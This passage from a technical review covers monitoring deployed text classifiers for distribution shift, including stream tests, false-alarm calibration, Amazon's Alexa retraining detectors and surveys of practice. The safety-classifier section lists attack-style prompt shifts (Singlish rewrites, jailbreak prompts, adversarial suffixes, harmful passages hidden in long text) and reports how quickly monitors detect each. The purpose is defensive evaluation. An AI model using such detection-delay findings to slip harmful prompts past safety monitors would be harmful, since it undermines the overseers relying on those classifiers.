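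A changed label mix could still explain why random choice did so well in KARITA. Source documents that resemble a random sample of later laws tend to have the later mix of subject areas. Training on them moves the classifier towards that mix, even if none of the sampled laws was unusual. The three detectors instead select documents that the classifier is uncertain about, that are distant, or that are full of rare concepts, and these may have a different mix from the target period as a whole.

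The comparison does not include a predicted-label signal, which could have revealed part of this change. Its usefulness would have depended on how it handled unlabeled laws, because the classifier gave no label to more than a quarter of them. A monitor that counted only assigned labels would have missed those laws, while one that treated "no label" as an extra category would probably have raised an alarm at once.

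## Experiments on simulated and replayed streams

A deployed monitor processes documents in the order they arrive and must raise an alarm at the right time. Stream experiments measure the delay between a shift and the alarm, and how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has shifted. AUROC doesn't measure this delay because it doesn't account for time. In most stream experiments, researchers join ordinary documents to shifted ones, so they know exactly where the shift begins, while in a few they replay dated posts.

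### Windows and running sums

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt sent to a language model is unsafe. The main monitor is a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these scores. It stores an early set of scores as a reference, keeps the latest w scores in a window, and computes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

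D = maxₛ |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90 of 100 reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 65 of the latest 100 are, the gap at 0.1 is 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. The window of latest scores moves forward by one score with each new prompt, and the monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

A kernel test compares the embeddings in a window with those in the reference, since embeddings have too many dimensions to compare by cumulative distribution. It measures the similarity of two embeddings as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the window, plus the average within the reference, minus twice the average between the two. If these averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the squared MMD is 0.4. If all three are 0.6,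 it is zero. The test can detect changes that leave the mean embedding unchanged, such as a cluster splitting into two on opposite sides of its old centre.

Both tests forget a document once it leaves the window. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the new document's signal exceeds its reference mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Saeed and colleagues set k to 0.5, so if the signal stays 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, the total grows by 1 per document and reaches 10 after ten documents. If the signal stays only 0.3 above, the total tends to fall back to zero. Evans and G'Sell apply the multiplicative form of this procedure to likelihood ratios, which is equivalent because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms.

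### Repeated testing

A monitor may run a test after every document, so its overall chance of a false alarm can be much higher than the 5% rate of a single test. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated 100 values from an unchanging normal distribution. From the 20th value onwards, they tested after each new value whether the mean had moved. In 23% of simulations, at least one of the 81 tests raised a false alarm. If the tests had been independent, the figure would have been 98.4%.

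The overlap between successive samples accounts for the difference and makes the false-alarm rate hard to calculate. When two successive windows share most of their documents and the first triggers no alarm, the second probably won't either. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) explains that a fixed threshold then gives a false-alarm rate below the nominal one by an unknown amount.

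The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, makes the monitor too strict. To limit the chance of any false alarm in 14 daily tests to 20%, it allows each test only a 1.4% chance of one. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, found that this correction missed more real changes than a threshold set by simulation. To set that threshold, they generated many streams without a change, recorded the most extreme test result in each, and chose the value that only the permitted share of streams crossed.

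Both Leong and Saeed and colleagues set their thresholds this way, which makes them higher than the threshold for a single test. In a single test of 100 scores against 100 others, D exceeds 0.19 by chance about 5% of the time. In one of Leong's experiments with samples of that size, the calibrated threshold was 0.292. Increasing the reference sample to 500 scores lowered it to 0.187. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of the traffic, the monitor detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500.

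### Alarms from safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment covers four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small encoders, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each stream has 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
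- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety rules, from public databases
- harmful prompts with a suffix optimized to lower DeBERTa's score

Repeating each setting with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores gives 800 runs. A run counts as a detection if the alarm comes after the shift and the monitor raises no alarm on a paired stream of 500 harmless prompts. By this standard, the monitor detected 694 of the 800 shifts (86.8%). It raised an alarm at some point in every shifted stream. Of the 106 failures, 68 had an alarm before the shift and 45 had an alarm on the paired stream (seven had both).

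The early alarms are more serious than the rate of 86.8% suggests. The monitor cannot raise an alarm until it has processed two full windows, so it was active for only 300 prompts before the shift with the shorter window and 100 with the longer one. Even so, it raised a false alarm in 8.5% of runs. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day would get roughly 40 false alarms a day. The paired streams are not a fully independent check, because they contain the same 500 prompts as one of Leong's calibration streams.

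The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. It varied widely between classifiers and kinds of shift:

| Mean delay in prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Long text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
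| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |

The shortest delays are close to the minimum the test allows. Even if every shifted prompt scores above the whole reference set, each one adds only 0.01 to D in a window of 100, so D takes 19 to 30 prompts to rise from zero to a threshold between 0.187 and 0.292.

Leong states that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts are harmless and most of the later ones are harmful, so a classifier that works perfectly will produce much higher scores after the shift and set off the alarm. If a classifier mistakes harmful prompts for harmless ones, its scores will change less and the alarm will come later or not at all. A short delay in this table may therefore mean that the classifier is working.

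The long texts give further evidence that an alarm does not necessarily mean harm. The program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples, yet the monitor still raised its alarm after 25 to 47 prompts on average. In a smaller test, with jailbreak prompts inserted into streams for DeBERTa and Llama Guard, the monitor detected 17 of 20 shifts. Leong chose when the jailbreaks began and did not show that they were newer than the classifiers' training data, so this did not test change over time.

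### Scores compared with embeddings

Leong also ran the kernel test on embeddings for a subset of 120 streams. It detected all 120 shifts, each after exactly 100 prompts. The program tested only full windows of 100 prompts that began where the shift began, so this delay doesn't indicate the size of the shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, could raise an alarm while its window still held a mixture of old and new prompts. The kernel test's false-alarm rates ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard, measured on only 30 windows per classifier. Both tests can detect a shift this large, but the comparison doesn't establish which is faster or more sensitive.

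A window test has more difficulty detecting a shift that affects a smaller share of prompts. If 12% of prompts score above the reference range, D settles at around 0.12, below the thresholds of 0.187 and 0.292. In a simulation with that share, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 55% of the shifts, after an average of 1,421 prompts, while CUSUM detected all of them after 88. CUSUM could also detect a shift affecting 4% of prompts, but it needed about 930 prompts. Leong drew the shifted scores from a fitted normal distribution and started each detector at the moment of the shift, so these results are only a rough guide to performance on real traffic.

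### Mixed traffic

All the harmless prompts in the main experiment came from one collection. For a more realistic test, Leong scored 3,768 prompts with DeBERTa. About half came from that collection, and the rest were chat messages, creative writing, code and longer conversations. With the old threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

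CUSUM gave conflicting results on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of the same experiment. Leong did not find the reason, so CUSUM's advantage when only a small share of prompts is shifted may not hold in practice.

Creative writing caused most of the extra alarms. DeBERTa had scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test, so the false-alarm rate of 23.4% applies only to the remaining prompts. If the removed prompts were harmless, the classifier was wrong about most creative writing, and an alarm when it arrived would have been useful.

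### Which signals respond to which shifts

Leong's main monitor uses only the classifier's scores, whereas SHIFT-JEV, an October 2026 study by Saeed and colleagues, compares several signals on the same kinds of shift. They tested their option-choosing language model in two sizes, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on news topics, sentiment, yes-or-no questions and science questions. Each stream begins with 200 ordinary items, followed by 200 that are partly or wholly shifted.

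Four detectors each track one signal, either the top probability, entropy, nearest-neighbour distance or predicted labels. Two more track a risk score, which estimates the probability of error from uncertainty, format (the probability assigned to valid option numbers) and consistency (agreement after the options are reordered). The larger model's risk score omits consistency to save computation. Saeed and colleagues did not run format or consistency as separate stream detectors, so the results don't show what either detects alone.

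These are the detection rates when all 200 later items had shifted, with the smaller model's result first:

| Detector | New domain | New classes | New label mix | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, CUSUM | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Entropy, CUSUM | 33% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 5% | 4% / 4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, CUSUM | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
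| Risk score, CUSUM | 99% / 97% | 100% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 36% / 20% | 7% / 3% |
| Risk score, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 97% / 99% | 100% / 96% | 0% / 0% | 31% / 33% | 3% / 7% |
| Predicted labels, chi-squared | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

When some news topics were made 10 or 100 times rarer than others, only the predicted-label test detected the new label mix. The other signals missed it because each article still looked like the training data and the model's confidence stayed the same. The label test needed about 36 items, most of its 50-item window. When only half of the later items had shifted, it still detected 80% of the changes with the smaller model and 86% with the larger one.

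The detected change mostly did not hurt accuracy. The smaller model was right on 89–90% of the articles with the new mixes, compared with 78.5% of ordinary items from all four tasks. The larger model scored 91.3% and 87.4% on the new mixes, compared with 91.4% on the ordinary items. News is easier than the other tasks, so accuracy on news with the original mix would be a fairer baseline, but the study does not report it.

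New domains reduced accuracy far more. On banking requests with 77 possible labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 19.2% and the larger model's to 56.3%. Nearly every detector flagged this shift, but it was easy to detect. The ordinary tasks have few options per question, so a program that only counted options could have detected the banking requests. The risk score includes the number of options, and the predicted-label test has a separate category for previously unseen labels, so both used information that directly revealed the change of task.

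Entropy's poor results probably come from the same difference in the number of classes. A model that splits its probability equally between two classes has a normalized entropy of 1 if there are only two, but 0.16 if there are 77. The score for a banking request can therefore be low even when the model's prediction is quite uncertain.

Altered options were the hardest to detect. Adding a near-duplicate of one option lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 69.3%, about nine points below its usual level. Across all the alterations, the best detector flagged 70% of the changes, after 96 items on average. Nearest-neighbour distance flagged almost none, because it is computed from the input text without the options.

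Nearest-neighbour distance is also good at detecting changes in a stream but cannot identify individual errors. A CUSUM test on the distances detected at least 97% of the new domains and new classes, but a model that predicted errors from distances alone had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. A team could use the distances to detect that traffic has changed, but not to choose which documents to review.

Saeed and colleagues recommend running both the distance and predicted-label tests because between them they respond to all four kinds of shift. However, running both raises more false alarms than running one. If the false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be about 12% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one.

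SHIFT-JEV responds to an alarm by answering only when its risk score is below a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions, the smaller model had an error rate above 10% in 44% of streams, compared with 98% for a simpler system that ignored alarms. For the larger model, the share fell only from 100% to 84%, because it made many of its errors with high confidence. On the new classes, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

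### Replayed posts

Simulated streams change abruptly at a point the researcher chooses. Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, instead used 9,874 tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic and 2,405 Reddit posts from around the 2020 US election. They ran three sentiment classifiers on these posts and tracked daily measures such as the variability of confidence and the share of the most common predicted label. They report that their method had a detection rate of 100%, compared with 25% to 75% for four measures of change in word weights or embeddings.

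The comparison is weak evidence for their method. The sensitivity column lists distances or similar scores for the other methods but a 23.4% drop in accuracy for the winning method. Measuring that drop requires true labels, which the method is meant to do without. Bansal and Gangwani also give no false-alarm rate, and a detector that raised an alarm every day would have a detection rate of 100%. All five detection rates are multiples of 25%, so there may have been as few as four cases. The time span is also unclear, because the paper dates the tweets to January–June 2020 but describes them as covering more than 390 days.

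### Natural order and gradual change

Neither Leong nor Saeed and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on traffic in its natural order. Real documents often arrive in groups, such as a day of messages about one event, and their content drifts slowly. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested the effect of this ordering on two real data streams. With thresholds calibrated on shuffled data, 68% to 99% of runs in the original order raised an alarm, although the researchers had added no change. With a correction for the dependence between neighbouring items, 56% to 74% of runs still raised false alarms. Calibrating on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to detect a corruption that the researchers added.

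Detectors can raise false alarms even when they have true labels. *What Changed?* (2026), a comparison on synthetic streams, reports that DDM and EDDM, two detectors that track the classifier's actual errors, raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tested.

Detection also takes longer when the shift is gradual. When Leong phased in the shifted prompts over 50 steps, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took 94 prompts to raise an alarm. Over 200 steps, it took 210 prompts and missed one shift in ten. None of these simulations covers the much slower changes that happen in text over years. They also leave out ontology signals, so it remains untested whether a rise in rare concepts would give an earlier warning than the classifier's outputs.

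A detection delay counted in documents matters more when documents arrive slowly. A busy chat service may receive 40 prompts in a second. The European Union collection has about 500 laws a year, so 40 laws take about a month to arrive. At that rate, the 930 items that CUSUM needed to detect the weakest shift would take almost two years.

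## Reports from deployed systems and surveys of practice

Companies publish little about detectors in live use. The most detailed accounts come from Amazon, which tried to use label-free signals to decide when to retrain the language-understanding models of Alexa, its voice assistant.

### Which Alexa models need an update

Alexa turns speech into text and then classifies the text. For "play Hello by Adele", the model chooses an intent (playing music) and fills slots (the song "Hello" and the artist "Adele"). Amazon's error rate is the number of wrong intents and slots divided by the number of slots in the correct answer, plus one for the intent. If the model gets only the artist wrong in this request, the error rate is 1/3.

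*Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models* tested the idea only on past data from a German system. The data covered 52 successive three-week cycles for each of four domains: music, shopping, video and smart home. The researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the rise in a model's error rate from changes in embeddings and confidence, and from how easily a separate classifier can tell old requests from new ones. On average, its predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points for music and 3.0 for video. The 0.9-point error is large given that the error rate for music never changed by more than 2.9 points.

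A second experiment tested whether the regression could identify updates that Amazon could skip. It used 61 cycles of music requests, which gave 60 decisions. Skipping an update counted as correct if the old model's error rate on later requests was at most one point above the updated model's. The regression selected 45 updates to skip, and 37 of those skips (82.2%) were correct. But skipping would have been correct in 46 of the 60 cases, so choosing 45 updates at random would have given about 34 or 35 correct skips. The standard deviation of that number is 1.4, so luck could explain the difference. With a stricter limit of half a point, 17 of 22 skips were correct, against about 13 expected by chance.

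A live system would face a harder problem. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, so most of the regression's predictions were made after training partly on later cycles. Each test also skipped only one update. A team that skipped three updates in four would often keep the same model for several cycles, and its losses could build up.

### Need-based retraining

Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates*, describe how Amazon then built a detector for the live assistant. They met four obstacles:

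| Obstacle | Solution |
|---|---|
| Each domain has its own model, and the models have two different architectures | Train one detector per architecture |
| Work on the next release starts before the current one is in use | Use requests that arrive while engineers are still building the current release |
| Each domain has few past releases to learn from | Pool the domains, which gives 134 examples for one architecture and 100 for the other |
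| Recent requests have no labels | Use automatic transcripts and the domains that the system predicts |

With the solution to the second obstacle, the detector evaluates each model on requests from before that model was deployed, so it cannot respond to later changes.

The new detector also has a simpler task than the 2021 regression, because it predicts only whether the error rate will rise, not by how much. Do and colleagues started with 17 measures of difference between the training data, an earlier labelled test set and the recent requests. Automatic selection kept between one and four of them, always including the change in the slot classifier's mean confidence and never the measure of changed word frequencies. For these models, an uncertainty signal averaged over a batch was therefore more useful than a vocabulary signal.

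On past releases of the first architecture, the detector marked 43 models as safe to keep, and 31 of them (72.1%) had not got worse. On the second, it marked 33, and 25 of them (75.8%) had not got worse. Random choice would have been right 47% and 45% of the time. The detector's figures are probably a little optimistic, because they come from the best of six versions compared on the same data. Even so, about a quarter of the models it would have kept had got worse.

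A model can also get worse because requests have become harder, in which case a retrained model may do no better. The offline test compared each model with its own earlier error rate, whereas the 2021 experiment on skipping updates compared it with a retrained model, which is more relevant.

Amazon then ran a ten-day online experiment in which some customers used a system with every domain's model retrained, and others used a system with only the models that the detector selected retrained, about half of them. Do and colleagues found no significant increase in any error metric in the second system, and the cost of the graphics processors used for training fell by 46.4%. They computed the metrics automatically for the whole assistant, including speech recognition, so the metrics do not measure the classifiers' accuracy on labelled requests.

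The experiment is good evidence that Amazon could leave these models in place for ten days without an obvious loss, but weaker evidence for the detector. Retraining a random half of the models would have saved about as much money, and customers might not have noticed that either. Do and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no retrained models would have been a useful comparison, but they didn't want to expose customers to the risk. They also don't report the size of the differences or their margins of error, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

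### Eighteen months at a monitoring vendor

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) reports on 18 months of monitoring text embeddings with software from Fiddler AI. Most of the researchers worked at Fiddler, which sells the software.

The method turns embeddings into a simple set of counts:

1. Group the embeddings of the reference documents into a fixed number of clusters, and record the share of documents in each.
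2. Assign every new document to the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. Compare the new shares with the old ones.

For the last step, the software uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the old and new shares and M is their average, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when P and Q have the same cluster shares and 0.69 when they have no cluster in common. If three clusters go from shares of 60%, 30% and 10% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.036.

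This score resembles a predicted-label signal, with clusters in place of labels. It can detect a change in the mix of topics without a classifier. But every document goes to its nearest cluster, however far away that is, so a document on a new subject is counted in an existing cluster. If documents on new subjects fall into the clusters in the usual proportions, the score does not change.

In one deployment, the software monitored search queries on an online design platform. It compared 1.3 million queries, received over two and a half months at roughly 17,000 a day, with a reference set of 500,000. In the fifth week the daily score rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. Engineers found that someone had that week changed how the data pipeline handled such queries.

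The alarm led engineers to a real change, and a changed pipeline may need repair rather than retraining. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether search results got worse, how many other alarms the software raised, or which problems it missed. The paper's "Deployment case study" section uses newsgroup posts with simulated drift, so it does not add a second live example.

They propose choosing an embedding model by its sensitivity, or how strongly the score responds to a changed mix of documents. On three public collections, the score responded weakly with older word embeddings (Word2Vec), and using more than about ten clusters helped little. A more sensitive score also responds more strongly to harmless shifts, so it is not necessarily a better alarm.

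### Finding the words behind an alarm

Fiddler's customers wanted to know what had changed as well as how much, so the company added sample documents and a list of distinctive words for each cluster. IBM's system DetAIL (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) looks for the cause of a change within a single document.

DetAIL uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an embedding and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on the classifier's training documents, so it reconstructs unfamiliar embeddings less well. DetAIL converts the network's loss L into a similarity score, e^−L, and flags documents that score below 0.995. It then hides each word in turn and recomputes the score. If hiding a word raises the score from 0.88 to 0.93, that word contributed 0.05 to the drift.

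In the paper's example, the network was trained on reviews of insurance companies and then given a news sentence that blamed bad sleep on a person's parents. The sentence scored 0.881, and "sleep" and "parents" were among the words that lowered the score. DetAIL also compares whole collections by their grammatical patterns and by how often they name people, places and organizations.

Such an explanation can help a reviewer decide quickly whether a flagged document belongs to a new subject. But it explains the detector's score, not the classifier's errors. Hiding one word at a time can also miss a cause. If a sentence contains two unfamiliar words and either alone makes it unusual, hiding one may barely change the score.

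IBM built DetAIL into Watson OpenScale, its monitoring product, but Madaan and colleagues report results only on public collections. With insurance reviews as the training data, the average of DetAIL's accuracies on ordinary and drifted texts was 98.6% when the drifted texts were film reviews and 81.6% when they were restaurant reviews. Madaan and colleagues say that early detection lets a team retrain when necessary rather than on a schedule, but they do not test this on any sequence of documents.

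### When the thesaurus changes

An ontology signal needs its own maintenance because the thesaurus behind it changes. MeSH had 27,149 headings in 2014, and the US National Library of Medicine revises it every year. Papanikolaou, Tsoumakas and colleagues (2017) report in *Large-Scale Online Semantic Indexing of Biomedical Articles* that the library adds, deletes and merges concepts, and that some concepts change meaning but keep their names.

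A new edition can raise or lower a document's ontology score without any change to the text. Suppose the library adds a heading for a treatment that many training articles already mention. If a team installs the new edition but keeps its old concept counts, the treatment appears never to have occurred in training, and under Liu and colleagues' formula it raises the score as much as a truly new concept would. Merging headings can lower the score. If two headings each occur in 2% of training articles, and never in the same one, the merged heading occurs in 4% and contributes 3.2, compared with 3.9 for each original heading.

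A team can prevent these false changes by recording which edition produced each score and processing the training and new documents with the same edition. When it installs a new edition, it must recount the concepts in the training documents and set the threshold again. Scoring one batch with both editions would show how much of any jump comes from the thesaurus.

Recounting does not help when a concept's meaning changes. Papanikolaou and colleagues give the example of a disease that articles link to quite different factors in 1990 and in 2010. The heading is the same in both years, so the ontology signal cannot detect the change, although a vocabulary signal might.

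MeSH headings are also the labels in MEDLINE, the library's database of articles. A classifier trained before a heading existed cannot assign it, and a new heading begins with few or no labelled examples. Even established headings can be rare. In a subset of 4.3 million articles, fewer than half of the 26,509 headings had more than 500 examples.

In 2014, people still did most of this indexing. Software suggested headings to them and, for journals where it was accurate enough, did the work of junior indexers, with senior staff revising the results. Human indexers took an average of 90 days to finish 75% of new articles, at $9.40 per article. A monitor that used their headings as true labels would have measured accuracy about three months late for many articles.

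### What teams monitor

Two reviews by overlapping groups of researchers cover the monitoring of machine-learning systems, not only text classifiers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) covers 136 studies. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources and includes only approaches with evidence that practitioners had developed or used them. Both reviews include academic publications and "gray" literature, such as preprints, blogs and product websites.

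In the 2025 review, input change was the most commonly monitored aspect of the data, making up 26% of the monitored aspects in gray literature and 18% in academic literature. In the 2026 review, the most common subjects of monitoring were operational performance (such as response time and cost), changes in input features, safety, and changes in predictions. Comparing embeddings was less common than checking against thresholds and rules or measuring the distance between distributions. Only two sources reported monitoring concept shift.

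These figures count publications, not teams. In the 2026 review, 39 of the 94 sources were product websites, and a website that advertises a drift chart counts as evidence of monitoring even if customers don't use the chart.

The 2026 review describes obstacles to checking an alarm against measured accuracy, but gives no figure for how often teams do so. Fifteen sources report that true labels arrive late or never, or that acting on a prediction removes them. For example, if a bank blocks a payment because a classifier flags it as fraud, nobody may find out whether it was. Fifteen sources also report poor alerts, including false alarms that lead engineers to ignore the monitor.

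The review also counts how many sources evaluate the monitors they describe. Of 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Some of these evaluations measure speed or business results rather than whether alarms were correct, so not all nine necessarily checked alarms against accuracy. Of the 45 sources without a formal evaluation, 42 are gray literature, mostly product pages.

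Publication is also selective. A vendor has reason to describe an alarm that uncovered a pipeline change, but little reason to describe months of useless alarms. A company that abandons a detector may publish nothing. The published cases therefore show that detectors can find real problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often an average detector does.

### From a flag to a retrained classifier

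Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software usually handles detection and alerts, while people still do much of the configuration and analysis. For a text classifier, the stages lead to a workflow like this:

1. The team chooses a reference period, the signals and their thresholds.
2. The detector scores new documents, adds suspect ones to a review queue, and raises an alarm if a whole batch looks different.
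3. An engineer looks for a technical cause, such as a changed pipeline, a new embedding model or a new edition of the thesaurus.
4. If there is none, reviewers label a sample of documents.
5. The team estimates accuracy and decides whether to retrain the classifier, change a threshold or do nothing.
6. Before release, the team compares the retrained classifier with the old one on recent labelled documents that neither has trained on.

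Step 3 is often the hardest. In the 2026 review, 31 sources reported difficulty finding the cause of a problem among connected components, more than reported any other challenge, but few offered a way to do it.

For step 4, the 2026 review recommends labelling a selection of unflagged documents as well as flagged ones, because otherwise nobody can tell what the detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 documents. Reviewers label 200 random flagged documents and find 60 errors (30%), then label 200 random unflagged documents and find 10 errors (5%). This implies about 300 errors among the flagged documents and 450 among the unflagged ones. The classifier's overall error rate is therefore about 7.5%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the detector has caught only about 40% of the errors. Many teams would naturally label only the flagged documents, so they would see the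 high error rate there but not know about the other 450 errors.

At MEDLINE's 2014 price of $9.40 per article, labelling those 400 documents would cost $3,760. Labelling all 10,000 would cost $94,000.

Flagged documents are unusual by design, so retraining a classifier on them alone may make it worse on ordinary ones. The team can mix in ordinary documents or weight each labelled document by the number of documents it represents. In the example, the weight is 5 for each labelled flagged document and 45 for each labelled unflagged one.

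If retraining changes the classifier's encoder, the embeddings change too, and the team has to recompute the detector's stored averages, covariances, cluster centres and thresholds. The classifier's confidence levels may also shift. The 2026 review advises teams to test new thresholds on a later period than the one used to set them, and to check them against actual outcomes or expert judgement. A threshold that raises few alarms on recent documents may do so only because it was adjusted to a classifier that is making more mistakes.
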